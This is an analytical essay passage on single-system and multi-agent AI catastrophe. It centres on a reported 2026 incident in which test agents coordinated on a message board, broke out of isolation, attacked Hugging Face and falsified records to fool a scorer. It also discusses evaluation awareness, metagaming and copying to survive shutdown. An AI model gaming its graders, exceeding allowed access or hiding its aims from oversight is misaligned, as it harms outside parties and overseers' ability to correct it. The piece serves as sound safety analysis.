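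The programs of 2010 and 2012 didn't resist being stopped either. When the exchange paused trading in the E-mini, no program tried to get around the halt. A more capable AI system might look for another way to complete its task, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Knight's program ran for 45 minutes without doing anything to avoid being shut down, so an agent that hid its activity or copied itself elsewhere could be much harder to stop.

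### Experiments with AI agents in markets

In 2025, Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which language models act for both customers and businesses. In the main experiments, 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or home-improvement contractors among 300 business agents. The customer agents could search, exchange messages, compare offers and pay.

The best models came close to ideal results for customers, but only when the search tool showed them the right businesses. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a quick reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality. If real customers' agents behaved this way, a business that paused to check its offers would lose sales to one that didn't. The same kind of pressure drives the flash economy, although here it came from a flaw in the customers' agents that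 developers might be able to correct.

The researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate customers, for instance by hiding instructions in their messages. Some models sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses, while others resisted every attempt. An average across models would hide this difference. A market would be much easier to exploit if most customers used one of the vulnerable models.

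The economist Alejandro Lopez-Lira built a simulated stock market for *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), in which language models traded through an order book, as on a real exchange. He gave the models different roles, such as buying shares that looked cheap or following recent price movements. The models kept to their roles, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that models given similar instructions could react to news in the same way.

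That could remove something that helped to end the Flash Crash, when prices recovered because some traders were willing to buy while others were still selling. If most traders relied on the same model, a five-second halt might only give them time to reach the same decision again. Neither experiment tested this, and both used simulated markets with no real money at stake.

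## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. Unlike Knight's trading program in 2012, which did nothing to get around its limits, these agents worked together to get around theirs.

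Most of what is known comes from two reports published on 26 August, one of them by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what the agents did and how they reasoned about it. To prepare it, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

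### From a missing file to a message board

The behaviour began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it couldn't reach. It tried and failed to get onto the internet through a shared store of software packages, one of the few services open to it. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents for it. Agents that found the note began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, partly by using what they had learned from one another's notes.

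In late June, agents taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can find and use security flaws in software, gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents disabled the store. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted its security tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident response leaders still didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

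By the next day, agents had begun a new one. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, many with tasks that were probably impossible. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

The main board started when one agent decided its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store, and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

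### Why they attacked

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended method. So hundreds of them worked on ways to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace the test programs with easier ones, and others tried to falsify their own records.

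The agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to defeat a check that they wrongly believed OpenAI's scorer ran on those records. Wijk and colleagues understand that the scorer didn't read the records at all, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by handing in the answers they already had.

On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to extract private data from the company's systems, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access in several parts.

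Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven showed interest in learning about the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%. An AI model classified the agents, and the investigators had little time to check its work.

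OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions, as does Hugging Face's later technical account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the sampled agents were looking for both solutions and a way to fool the scorer, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis. But the difference helps explain why the agents cooperated. The solution to one task helps only the agents with that task, whereas a way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent on the board.

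None of these accounts describes an attempt to do damage for its own sake. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

### How they worked together

An agent with an unusually large computing budget became the main coordinator of the cheating projects. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that could be traced to it. The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

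Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for volunteers with little budget left. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent told it that the scorer would fail it anyway, so it had no score to lose, and that the results would save hundreds of others. The first agent appears to have then run the experiment.

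The coordination often failed. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Other agents overwrote shared files that one agent had asked them to leave alone.

OpenAI had trained the main model to keep working on long tasks and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. In some training runs, agents also used improvised channels when the tool was off, and training rewarded them for it. This is a plausible source of the cooperation, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training.

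### Which agents stayed out

Most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the board. Of the 533 active on it during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues describe one that refused outright because it judged the activity malicious. Another took part but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email the owner of a private dataset and ask for access, and that agent dropped the idea.

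Many of the agents that joined recognised that the attack was outside their task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". If other agents reasoned the same way, each one that joined gave the next more reason to join.

No agent told a human what was happening. The investigators searched about 1,300 records and found only three to six agents that considered telling one. One noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them wasn't its task.

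### Discovery and shutdown

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board, including the coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs. This can't have been a response to the attack, because OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were involved until eight days later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
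| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents breaking into its own research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible, tells Hugging Face and blocks ExploitGym |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
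| 23 July | OpenAI reports that it has shut down all work using that family of research models |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model and models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version |

On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered, partly by accident, that they had been investigating the same attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that it had found during its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

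OpenAI moved the main model's files to restricted storage. It would decide job by job whether the model could be used again, with limits on network access and closer monitoring, rather than restart all the stopped work on one date. OpenAI says the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That claim is easier to make once the company knows what to look for.

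OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Its report describes agents using improvised message boards in May, June and July, though the full combination may still have been rare across all of its work. OpenAI also says that the large scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

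### What the investigators couldn't establish

OpenAI set the dates of the outside investigation, agreed on its questions, and could remove confidential information from the report. Wijk and colleagues, who took no payment, say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. They couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test, for example, how it would have behaved if its task had been possible.

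The three investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used AI agents to search it, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and judging the agents it was studying too charitably, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The agents being studied had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records, although all the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

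Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The second question matters more for judging the risk of a catastrophe.

### One system or many?

All the agents came from one developer. About 95% of those in the attack were copies of a single research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether they count as one system depends on what they shared. Copies of a model share its *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds. Agents can also share goals, messages and an off-switch that lets one person or company stop them all.

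| What the agents share | July attack | Takeover by one system | Flash economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly all ran one model | Yes, if the system copies itself | Not required |
| Goals | Separate tasks, but the same obstacle | Yes | No, each AI-run company seeks its own gain |
| Messages | Yes, through the board | Useful for coordinating copies | Yes, through offers and contracts |
| Off-switch | Yes, OpenAI's | At first, until the system escapes | No |

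Because the agents shared weights, their 90% participation rate is weaker evidence of social pressure than it would be for 533 unrelated people. The result is closer to one decision-maker facing a similar choice hundreds of times. Behavior may also depend on the instructions and software a model runs with. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with those of a commercial product.

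The agents' goals were less unified than in a takeover by one system, because each agent had its own task to pass. But they weren't competing, so an agent lost nothing by sharing a new method, while a DAO in Critch's flash economy would lose business to its rivals by doing so. The agents' cooperation on the board is therefore poor evidence that agents working for competing companies would cooperate. The volunteers who risked their own tasks look more like parts of a single system, although many of them believed they would fail anyway.

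Messages made the biggest difference to what the agents could do. On 9 July, at least three agents separately worked out how to falsify parts of their own records, but their methods didn't spread. Another agent then posted a version that others could reuse, and by the end of the day at least 30 had falsified something. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this spread. The agents also needed vetoes and signatures, which shows that they didn't behave as a single mind, even with nearly identical weights.

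The clearest difference from the flash economy is that OpenAI, once it understood what was happening, could block the test and shut down the models without asking anyone's permission. No company could do that to hundreds of DAOs with different owners. But as at Knight Capital, the power to stop the program was of little use until someone knew it needed stopping.

It makes sense to count the agents as one system when retraining them or shutting them down, but OpenAI would have had to study them as a group to predict what they would do.

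### Did the process outlive its participants?

Parts of the July incident look like one of Critch's robust agent-agnostic processes, because new agents carried on what earlier ones had started. OpenAI erased the first message board on 6 July, and new agents had built another by 8 July. The agent that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of the software store.

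Training could explain the second board more simply. The main model was in training while the earlier board existed, and training had rewarded some of this behaviour. If the behaviour was already in the weights, erasing the messages would not remove it, and any number of copies could start again. The break-in on 19 July is better evidence for Critch's idea because it involved a different model, though one from the same developer.

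The events of 12 July count against it. After the coordinators and many other agents had stopped, the attack on Hugging Face faded instead of passing to new leaders. But the agents had also found little that helped them with the scorer, so it isn't clear whether that or the loss of so many agents mattered more.

### When the agents are separate

OpenAI's agents were much less effective when acting alone. Like the agents in July, the agent that tried to reach the internet on 8 May had an impossible task and a reason to look for a way out, but it had no other agents to learn from, and it failed. Later agents succeeded with help from the board, but they may also have been more capable by then, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of communication.

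According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI has said that other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and a company called Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. They therefore can't count as further attacks by the same group of agents.

Models from different developers were used on opposite sides of the July attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used language models to help detect the intrusion and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

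This was a small failure caused by many interacting systems. The providers had good reason to block requests that looked like hacking, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards so that its test would measure the models' full abilities. Together, these decisions left the attackers with fewer restrictions than the defenders. Hugging Face could solve the problem by changing models, but people in Critch's story have no such easy solution once they depend on the DAOs for food.

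### How far this was from a catastrophe

Hugging Face fixed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. By 16 July, it had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. Both companies could still repair or switch off their own systems, so neither the attack nor the trouble with the commercial models shows what would happen if nobody could do either.

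The agents also lacked the hidden plan to disempower people that takeover by one system requires. They tried hard to deceive an automated scorer, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. Some gave up their own runs, although according to the argument behind Bostrom's scenario, a system will try to stay switched on. But losing one run may matter little to a group of copies, so this is weak evidence that such a group would accept a complete shutdown.

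Competition between rival owners drives the flash economy, but OpenAI's agents had one owner and no customers. The attack shows that a large group of agents can organise itself in a few days without anyone asking it to, which makes one step of Critch's story easier to believe. It provides no evidence on whether competition would then stop people from turning such a group off.

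## Warning signs and the chance of reversal, compared

OpenAI could shut down the models behind the July 2026 attack once it knew what they had done. To stop a larger catastrophe, people would likewise need a sign that something was wrong and enough time to act on it. Such a sign is harder to get from one dangerous system than from many interacting ones, where people may see plenty of signs but disagree about what they mean.

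### Which kind gives more warning?

A misaligned system has a reason to hide its aims until it is strong, so the treacherous turn may be the first sign anyone sees. But it will have had weaker predecessors. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) argues that weak systems are easier to correct and more likely to misbehave where people will catch them, because they are worse at predicting what people will notice. If early systems lie to their developers or break out of test environments, their successors may have the same faults and more skill.

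The stage when a system seeks power clumsily enough to be noticed could be short. Carlsmith points out that a system needs much the same understanding to see that power is useful as to see that getting caught would hurt its goals. If it learns both at about the same time, it may skip this stage, even if AI improves gradually overall.

Many separate systems would probably show faults earlier than a single system would, since they are unlikely to all wait for the same moment. Christiano describes an automated factory that colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. Somebody would eventually notice that the money was missing, but would probably treat it as ordinary fraud at one company.

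Other faults have no single cause. Suppose 200 automated companies pump water from the same underground source, each taking half a percent of the total under a valid permit. The water is running out, but each company can truthfully say that closing it would make no visible difference. The early signs in the flash economy are even easier to misread, because they are good deals, accurate news stories and free houses.

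A catastrophe caused by many interacting systems would give more warning signs than a takeover by one, but the takeover might give a much clearer sign. If a developer finds a hidden copy of its model on a rented server, it knows what to shut down. A falling water table shows officials only that they have a problem, and the companies causing it will be supplying things that voters want.

Martin notes that many systems would give as little warning as one if AI systems plan far ahead from early on. Christiano's factory and its auditors would each work out that somebody would eventually catch them misbehaving, so both would behave well until they no longer had to.

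### Can tests reveal hidden aims?

Developers test AI systems before release partly to find hidden aims, but a test works only if the system behaves as it would outside the test. *Evaluation awareness* is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested.

In March 2026, OpenAI published measurements from work with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They covered a part of the o3 model's training that came before any safety training, was meant to make the model more capable, and included no alignment tests. When the model was given alignment tests, the share of samples in which its written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test rose from 2% at the start of this training to 20.6% by the end. On tests of ability, the share stayed at zero, so the model hadn't simply learned to call everything an alignment test.

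A broader habit, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*, became more common on both kinds of test. A model metagames when it reasons about graders, monitors or rewards that lie outside the situation it has been given. Later safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become better behaved for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

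Newer models are better at spotting tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the one from a test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so the results don't show whether models consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

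A model's answers are also a poor guide to what it has detected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a signal inside six openly available models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. The correlation between this signal and what the models wrote never exceeded 0.19, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that it was aware of being tested.

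A falling rate of stated evaluation awareness is therefore only mildly reassuring. Forkast reports that Apollo Research found stated awareness in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model's rates of evaluation awareness were "significant, and not always verbalized".

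The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes experiments in which Apollo Research edited models' reasoning. Covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers removed thoughts about being in a test and fell when they inserted such thoughts. The effect was clear but partial, and Hobbhahn offers several possible reasons, including that models may detect tests without saying so.

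Other evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they are being tested. According to Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, about three more weeks of training roughly doubled one open model's stated awareness of being tested, and research by Goodfire and the UK's AI Security Institute found that such awareness makes models look safer than they are. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most small effects on open models' answers.

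Part of the disagreement may come from how hard it is to read motives in a model's reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a metagaming model writes at length and goes back and forth between guesses about what the tester wants, so researchers can rarely trace its final action to one thought. The models may also differ in what they are aware of. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that a safety claim can mislead unless it states which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

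A simple calculation shows roughly how much awareness of being tested would matter if models did act on it. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a system is misaligned. A safe system passes every test, while a misaligned one passes every test it recognises and fails half of the others. The system then passes ten tests in a row.

| Share of tests a misaligned system recognises | Chance that this system is misaligned |
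|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 9,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 1,500 |
| 90% | About 1 in 16 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If the system recognises 20% of tests, testing is still very informative, but if it recognises 90%, ten passes give the developers almost no information. The middle rows optimistically assume that the system recognises tests at random. A system that recognises all the tests for hidden aims belongs in the bottom row, even if it misses the easy tests.

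Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. But even a perfect test for hidden aims would reveal little about a flash economy in which each company's AI openly does what its owner wants.

### When small fixes help and when they mislead

If AI improves slowly, people will find faults and try to fix them one at a time. Martin argues that the danger is greatest when these small fixes work on weak systems, give people confidence to hand over more power, and then fail on strong ones. If the fixes always work, people can correct their systems all the way to very advanced AI. If they never work, early systems will cause accidents that nobody can repair, which should persuade people to slow down.

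In a fast takeoff, including the flash economy, the quality of the fixes hardly matters, because nobody has time to apply them.

A toy model shows what the U-shape depends on. Suppose fixes have the same chance, *h*, of working on weak systems and later on strong ones. If they work on the weak systems, people go on to build strong ones, and disaster follows if the fixes fail there. If they fail on the weak systems, people stop. The chance of disaster is then

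h(1 − h)

which is zero at both ends and highest in the middle. Now suppose people stop only half the time when early fixes fail, and otherwise build the strong systems anyway. The chance of disaster becomes (1 − h²)/2.

| Chance that fixes work at each stage | Disaster, if people always stop after early fixes fail | Disaster, if they stop half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 19% | 47% |
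| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 75% | 19% | 22% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the right-hand column, the U disappears and better fixes make disaster less likely. In this model, the middle is the most dangerous place only if people stop more than half the time. Martin's hope that unfixable AI would at least frighten people in time therefore depends on how governments and companies respond to accidents.

Carlsmith gives examples of people holding back from risky technologies and of people failing to fix a known problem. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, perhaps less than they should have, and people have largely refrained from cloning humans. But climate change was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, national governments took an interest in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus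 began to form in the 1980s. The harm from a misaligned AI system could be quicker and easier to trace than climate change, which would help people respond. In the many-system stories, the harm is slow and hard to trace until late on.

Accidents can also make the next response worse, as in Martin's series of disasters that each leave society less able to cope. A warning shot is useful only if the people who have to respond are still able to. In the toy model, this damage would lower the chance that people stop.

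A fix that seems to work can remove the symptom and leave the cause. Carlsmith gives the example of a system whose developers penalise it for lying. It may learn not to lie, or it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect, and the training gives it information about which lies those are. The developers would see what looks like progress in either case.

### Early signals of collapse

People might get warning of a many-system failure without knowing anyone's aims. Researchers who study lakes, fisheries and the climate look for signs that a whole system is close to a sudden change. One sign is *critical slowing down*, in which the system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances.

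In the simplest version, a share *a* of any disturbance remains after each day, and a new random shock arrives:

tomorrow's deviation = a × today's deviation + shock

If the shocks have variance σ² (a measure of their typical size), the deviations settle down to a variance of

σ² / (1 − a²)

If σ² is the variance of the new disturbances each day, the variance of the system's swings is about 1.3σ² when half of each disturbance remains after a day and about 50σ² when 99% remains. Someone watching prices or delivery times would see the swings grow and last longer as the system lost its ability to recover.

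The same pattern can have harmless causes. If the shocks double in size, the variance rises fourfold, but the system may be no closer to collapse. The signal can also fail to appear. A sudden large shock can make a market collapse before any slowing shows, and a fault like Knight's comes from a mistake in installing software, which is unrelated to how well the market recovers.

When collapses are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose a detector catches 90% of coming collapses and gives a false alarm in 5% of ordinary months, and a collapse is coming in one month out of 200. Over 200 months it will give about ten false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so roughly one alarm in twelve is real. A researcher who tests the detector only on records that ended in collapse will find the 90% detection rate without learning how common false alarms are.

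Such a detector would work especially badly in a flash economy, because measuring recovery takes a long record of a system that usually returns to the same state. If DAO business doubles every week, it has no normal state to return to, and the whole record is a few months long. The method is better suited to the slower danger, in which people come to depend over years on services that might fail together. Even there, each false alarm would mean interrupting services that appear to be working well.

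### Is there time to act?

A warning helps only if people can use it before the point of no return. The condition is

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return

with both sides measured from the same starting moment. The table applies this to the real and imagined cases. An asterisk marks fiction, where the storyteller chose the figures, and some of the points of no return are inferences.

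| Case | Time to notice, decide and act | Time to the point of no return | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | About 13 minutes from the first sale to the automatic halt in the E-mini | Three business days, when buyers and sellers exchanged money and shares | Yes, except for trades the exchanges let stand |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Under 45 minutes, since the firm needed a rescue | No |
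| July 2026 attack | 18 days from the break-in to the last shutdown | Not reached | Yes |
| Flash economy* | More than a year | 6 to 12 months | No |
| Production web over years* | Longer than people had | Several years | No |
| Takeover by one system* | Until the system acts openly | Earlier, during its secret preparation | No |

The main delay came at a different stage in each case. Knight's staff noticed the unwanted positions at once but spent the 45 minutes trying to repair the program. If the losses came at a steady rate, the firm lost about $10 million a minute, and disconnecting the program after five minutes would have limited the loss to around $50 million instead of more than $460 million. OpenAI spent nine of its 18 days unaware that its agents were responsible, then started shutting things down within a day. In the slow production web scenario, people notice the problem early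 but never agree on what to do.

The July attack passes the test only because so much time was available. The agents made no lasting attempt to keep themselves running. If they had taken, say, a week to copy themselves somewhere OpenAI couldn't reach, the company would have noticed two days too late.

When something grows exponentially, noticing it while it is small leaves less time to stop it than its size suggests. Suppose people notice an automated industry when it is 1% of the size at which they could no longer stop it. They have 6.6 years if it doubles every year, but only 2.6 days if it grows sixfold a day, like the factories in Critch's story.

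### Resistance and regrowth

*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses *persistence* to mean how difficult it is to interrupt the harm from an AI system, which involves both preventing the system from doing anything further and halting the damage it has already set going. The paper compares halting the damage to stopping a row of dominoes partway, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones up again. When Knight stopped its program, it still had billions of dollars of shares to sell.

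A single misaligned system makes the first job hard because it resists. In a many-system catastrophe no unit has to resist, because others take the place of any that people shut down. The time this takes depends on how quickly the survivors grow. If they multiply by a factor *g* in each period, then after people destroy 90% of them the survivors need

log 10 / log g

periods to return to their old number.

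| Growth of the survivors | Time bought by destroying 90% | Time bought by destroying 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold every day | 1.3 days | 2.6 days |
| Doubling every month | 3.3 months | 6.6 months |
| Doubling every year | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

Leaving a tenth as many survivors only doubles the time they take to recover. If factories multiply sixfold a day, people would have to destroy five out of every six each day just to keep the number steady. With yearly doubling, one successful campaign leaves more than three years to write new rules. The surviving companies' sales could grow faster than either, since a company with idle machines can take over a closed rival's customers without building anything.

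The alternative is to stop every unit at once, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose there are 50 independent units and people have a 99% chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 50 is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605

or about 60%. To raise it to 95%, they would need to be about 99.9% reliable against each unit. If one of the 50 survives and multiplies sixfold a day, it replaces the other 49 in just over two days. With yearly doubling that takes more than five and a half years, so a single miss matters much less.

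The calculation is the same for many systems as for many copies of one. If a misaligned system has placed 50 copies of itself on separate computers, people again have about a 60% chance of removing them all. With 700 copies, roughly the number of agents in the July attack, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Carlsmith imagines a system with so many back-up copies that people could destroy them only by an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet. OpenAI had a mild version of this problem when it stopped its main research model and the models derived from it on 25 July, then found another version running four days later.

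The two cases do differ in how independent the failures are. Copies of one model share weaknesses, so a method that finds one may find them all. In the extreme case, where the method works on every copy or on none, the chance of complete success returns to 99%. But copies also share a purpose. They can warn one another, and a single survivor could carry on the whole plan. An ordinary DAO that escapes a shutdown has its own business to run and may have no reason to restore its rivals.

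### Switching off what people depend on

People may be able to turn a system off but unable to live without it. Suppose AI-run farms grow a share *s* of a country's food. The country stores enough food to feed everyone for 30 days, and farmers would need 180 days to replace the missing crops. If people switched the AI-run farms off, the stored food would cover the shortfall for 30/*s* days, which is long enough only if *s* is one-sixth or less.

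Rationing everyone to 80% of the food they normally eat would raise the limit to just over a third. With or without rationing, the country could pass the point of no return while people still grew most of its food, and officials would not see anything break. The limit depends on the size of the store and the time it takes to rebuild, so two countries that use the same amount of AI could be in very different positions.

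People could avoid the gap by building replacement farms, if the AI-run farms kept supplying food in the meantime. A company that wants to keep its customers has a reason to keep supplying them, at least until the last months, but a misaligned system that expects to be shut down may not. Sable, in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, creates this kind of dependence on purpose.

When there are many suppliers, people can easily close one and buy from the rest, but it is very hard to do without all of them at once, as in the flash economy by the end of its first year. This dependence is also harder to notice, because every individual shutdown that officials try will have gone well.

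### Would rival systems help?

Several AI systems of similar power might keep one another in check. Carlsmith expects that by the time any system could try to take over, people will have much better ways to detect and block it, some built with AI. Misaligned systems might also get in each other's way. For example, a DAO that learned about a rival's defended mine could profit by telling the police.

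Having many systems helps people here, because a secret is harder to keep when more systems know it. Suppose a group of DAOs shares a secret that would turn people against them, and each has an independent 5% chance of revealing it in a given year. The secret has about an 8% chance of lasting the year if 50 DAOs know it, and about an 86% chance if three do. In Critch's story, hundreds of DAOs give way to three dominant ones, so people lose most of this protection at about the time they most need it.

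None of the agents in the July attack told a human what was going on, which is discouraging. But they weren't competing, and no comparable incident has involved agents from rival companies.

Rivals can also reach agreements that leave people worse off. Critch's three DAOs divide the planet among themselves, and the two countries in *AI 2027* accept a treaty-enforcing system that neither can later overrule. People can still bargain with individual parties before such an agreement, but undoing it afterwards means opposing all of them at once.

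Constant conflict would be no better. Martin describes a failed version of the production web in which automated companies keep trying to defraud each other until they turn to physical attacks, and the fighting kills people as a side effect. People would benefit most from rivalry strong enough to prevent secrets without turning violent, but nothing in the stories makes that balance likely to last.

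Carlsmith also doubts that friendly systems would reliably win. If making a system safe is expensive or reduces its ability, people who use safe systems to restrain dangerous ones start at a disadvantage. A system that has behaved well for years might also change sides once others have caused enough disorder to make switching worthwhile. He thinks the number of systems matters less than whether people still have any say, just as chimpanzees gain no control over the world from the fact that no single human rules it.

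If people could neither remove such systems nor accept the consequences of trying, they might have to share power with them. Carlsmith thinks this could be possible, perhaps by confining a system to some limited area, but he regards it as a dire position that might not be stable. A system that has already taken power it wasn't given, and has goals for the distant future, would have a reason to take more.

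## Remedies: which work for one system, which for many

People can't count on rival AI systems to keep one another in check, so they need remedies of their own. In 2021, researchers argued at length in the comments under Critch's post about whether one remedy, single-system alignment, would prevent both kinds of catastrophe. Vanessa Kosoy, Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman thought it would remove most of the danger in Critch's stories, while Critch thought a large part would remain.

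### Would aligning each system be enough?

Kosoy objected that the companies in the story fail in the ordinary way, because their software is misaligned with the people who own or use it. On this view, the story gives no reason to look for a new kind of remedy.

Christiano asked what an aligned chief executive would decide, month by month, as its company stopped benefiting anyone. The machine economy in the story still gets electricity and new factories, so if food and oxygen are running out, an aligned company should put the same effort into securing those for its shareholders. Well before that, it should explain to its board what is going wrong. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest so much, but not why the proceeds never reach the owners.

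Another commenter replied that companies already maximise the value of their shares, which is different from the good of their shareholders. A company can raise its share price while poisoning the town where its shareholders live. This is a fair description of pollution, but it only partly explains how companies could cause extinction, since a company that suffocated all its shareholders would have failed them by any measure.

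Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, boards give up their check-ins with well-aligned automated executives to keep pace with rivals. He blames this on a failure of bargaining between the boards, and notes that competition law may hinder such a bargain. Christiano was not persuaded, and said that a system that keeps its board content while drifting away from what the board wants is a standard example of misalignment.

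This disagreement is partly about a word, but another commenter identified a factual question in it, which is how much work a check-in takes. If a few people can complete one within a couple of days, the system is only slightly misaligned and Critch's account is plausible. If a check-in takes much of the effort that went into training the system, the system was badly misaligned to begin with, and Christiano is right about where the fault lies.

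To show why small faults matter, Critch pointed out that 1 to the power of a million is 1, but 0.9999 to the power of a million is not. The second figure is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is effectively zero. To keep 90% after a million steps, a system could lose only about one part in ten million at each step.

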